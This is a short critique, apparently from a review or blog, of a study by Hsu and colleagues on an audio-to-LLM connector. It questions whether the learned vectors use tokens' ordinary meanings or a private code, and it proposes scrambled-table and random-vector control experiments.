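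Vectors made from text embeddings can therefore carry emotion as well as words, but they don't have to encode either as text. There are about $2^{231}$ ways to choose 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,064, compared with about $2^{17}$ ways to choose one. That is more than enough for a private code in which a particular mixture of tokens means "angry" or stands for the sound "sh". Listing the nearest tokens would then return real words that don't match what the vector encodes.

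Hsu and colleagues also scrambled which embedding belonged to which token inside the connector. Emotion accuracy fell to between 10% and 13%, and the word error rate rose above 97%. This doesn't establish that the tokens' ordinary meanings matter, because scrambling would be just as disruptive if the model used the tokens as a private code, with meanings unrelated to their usual ones. The backbone could have learned such a code, since the researchers also trained its attention weights in 24 of its 28 layers.

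A better test would scramble the connector's table before training and leave it scrambled, so that every token is paired with the wrong embedding. If the model still learned to transcribe equally well, its success would not depend on matching sounds to the right words. A third version, with random vectors in place of the embeddings, would show whether the model needs text embeddings at all.
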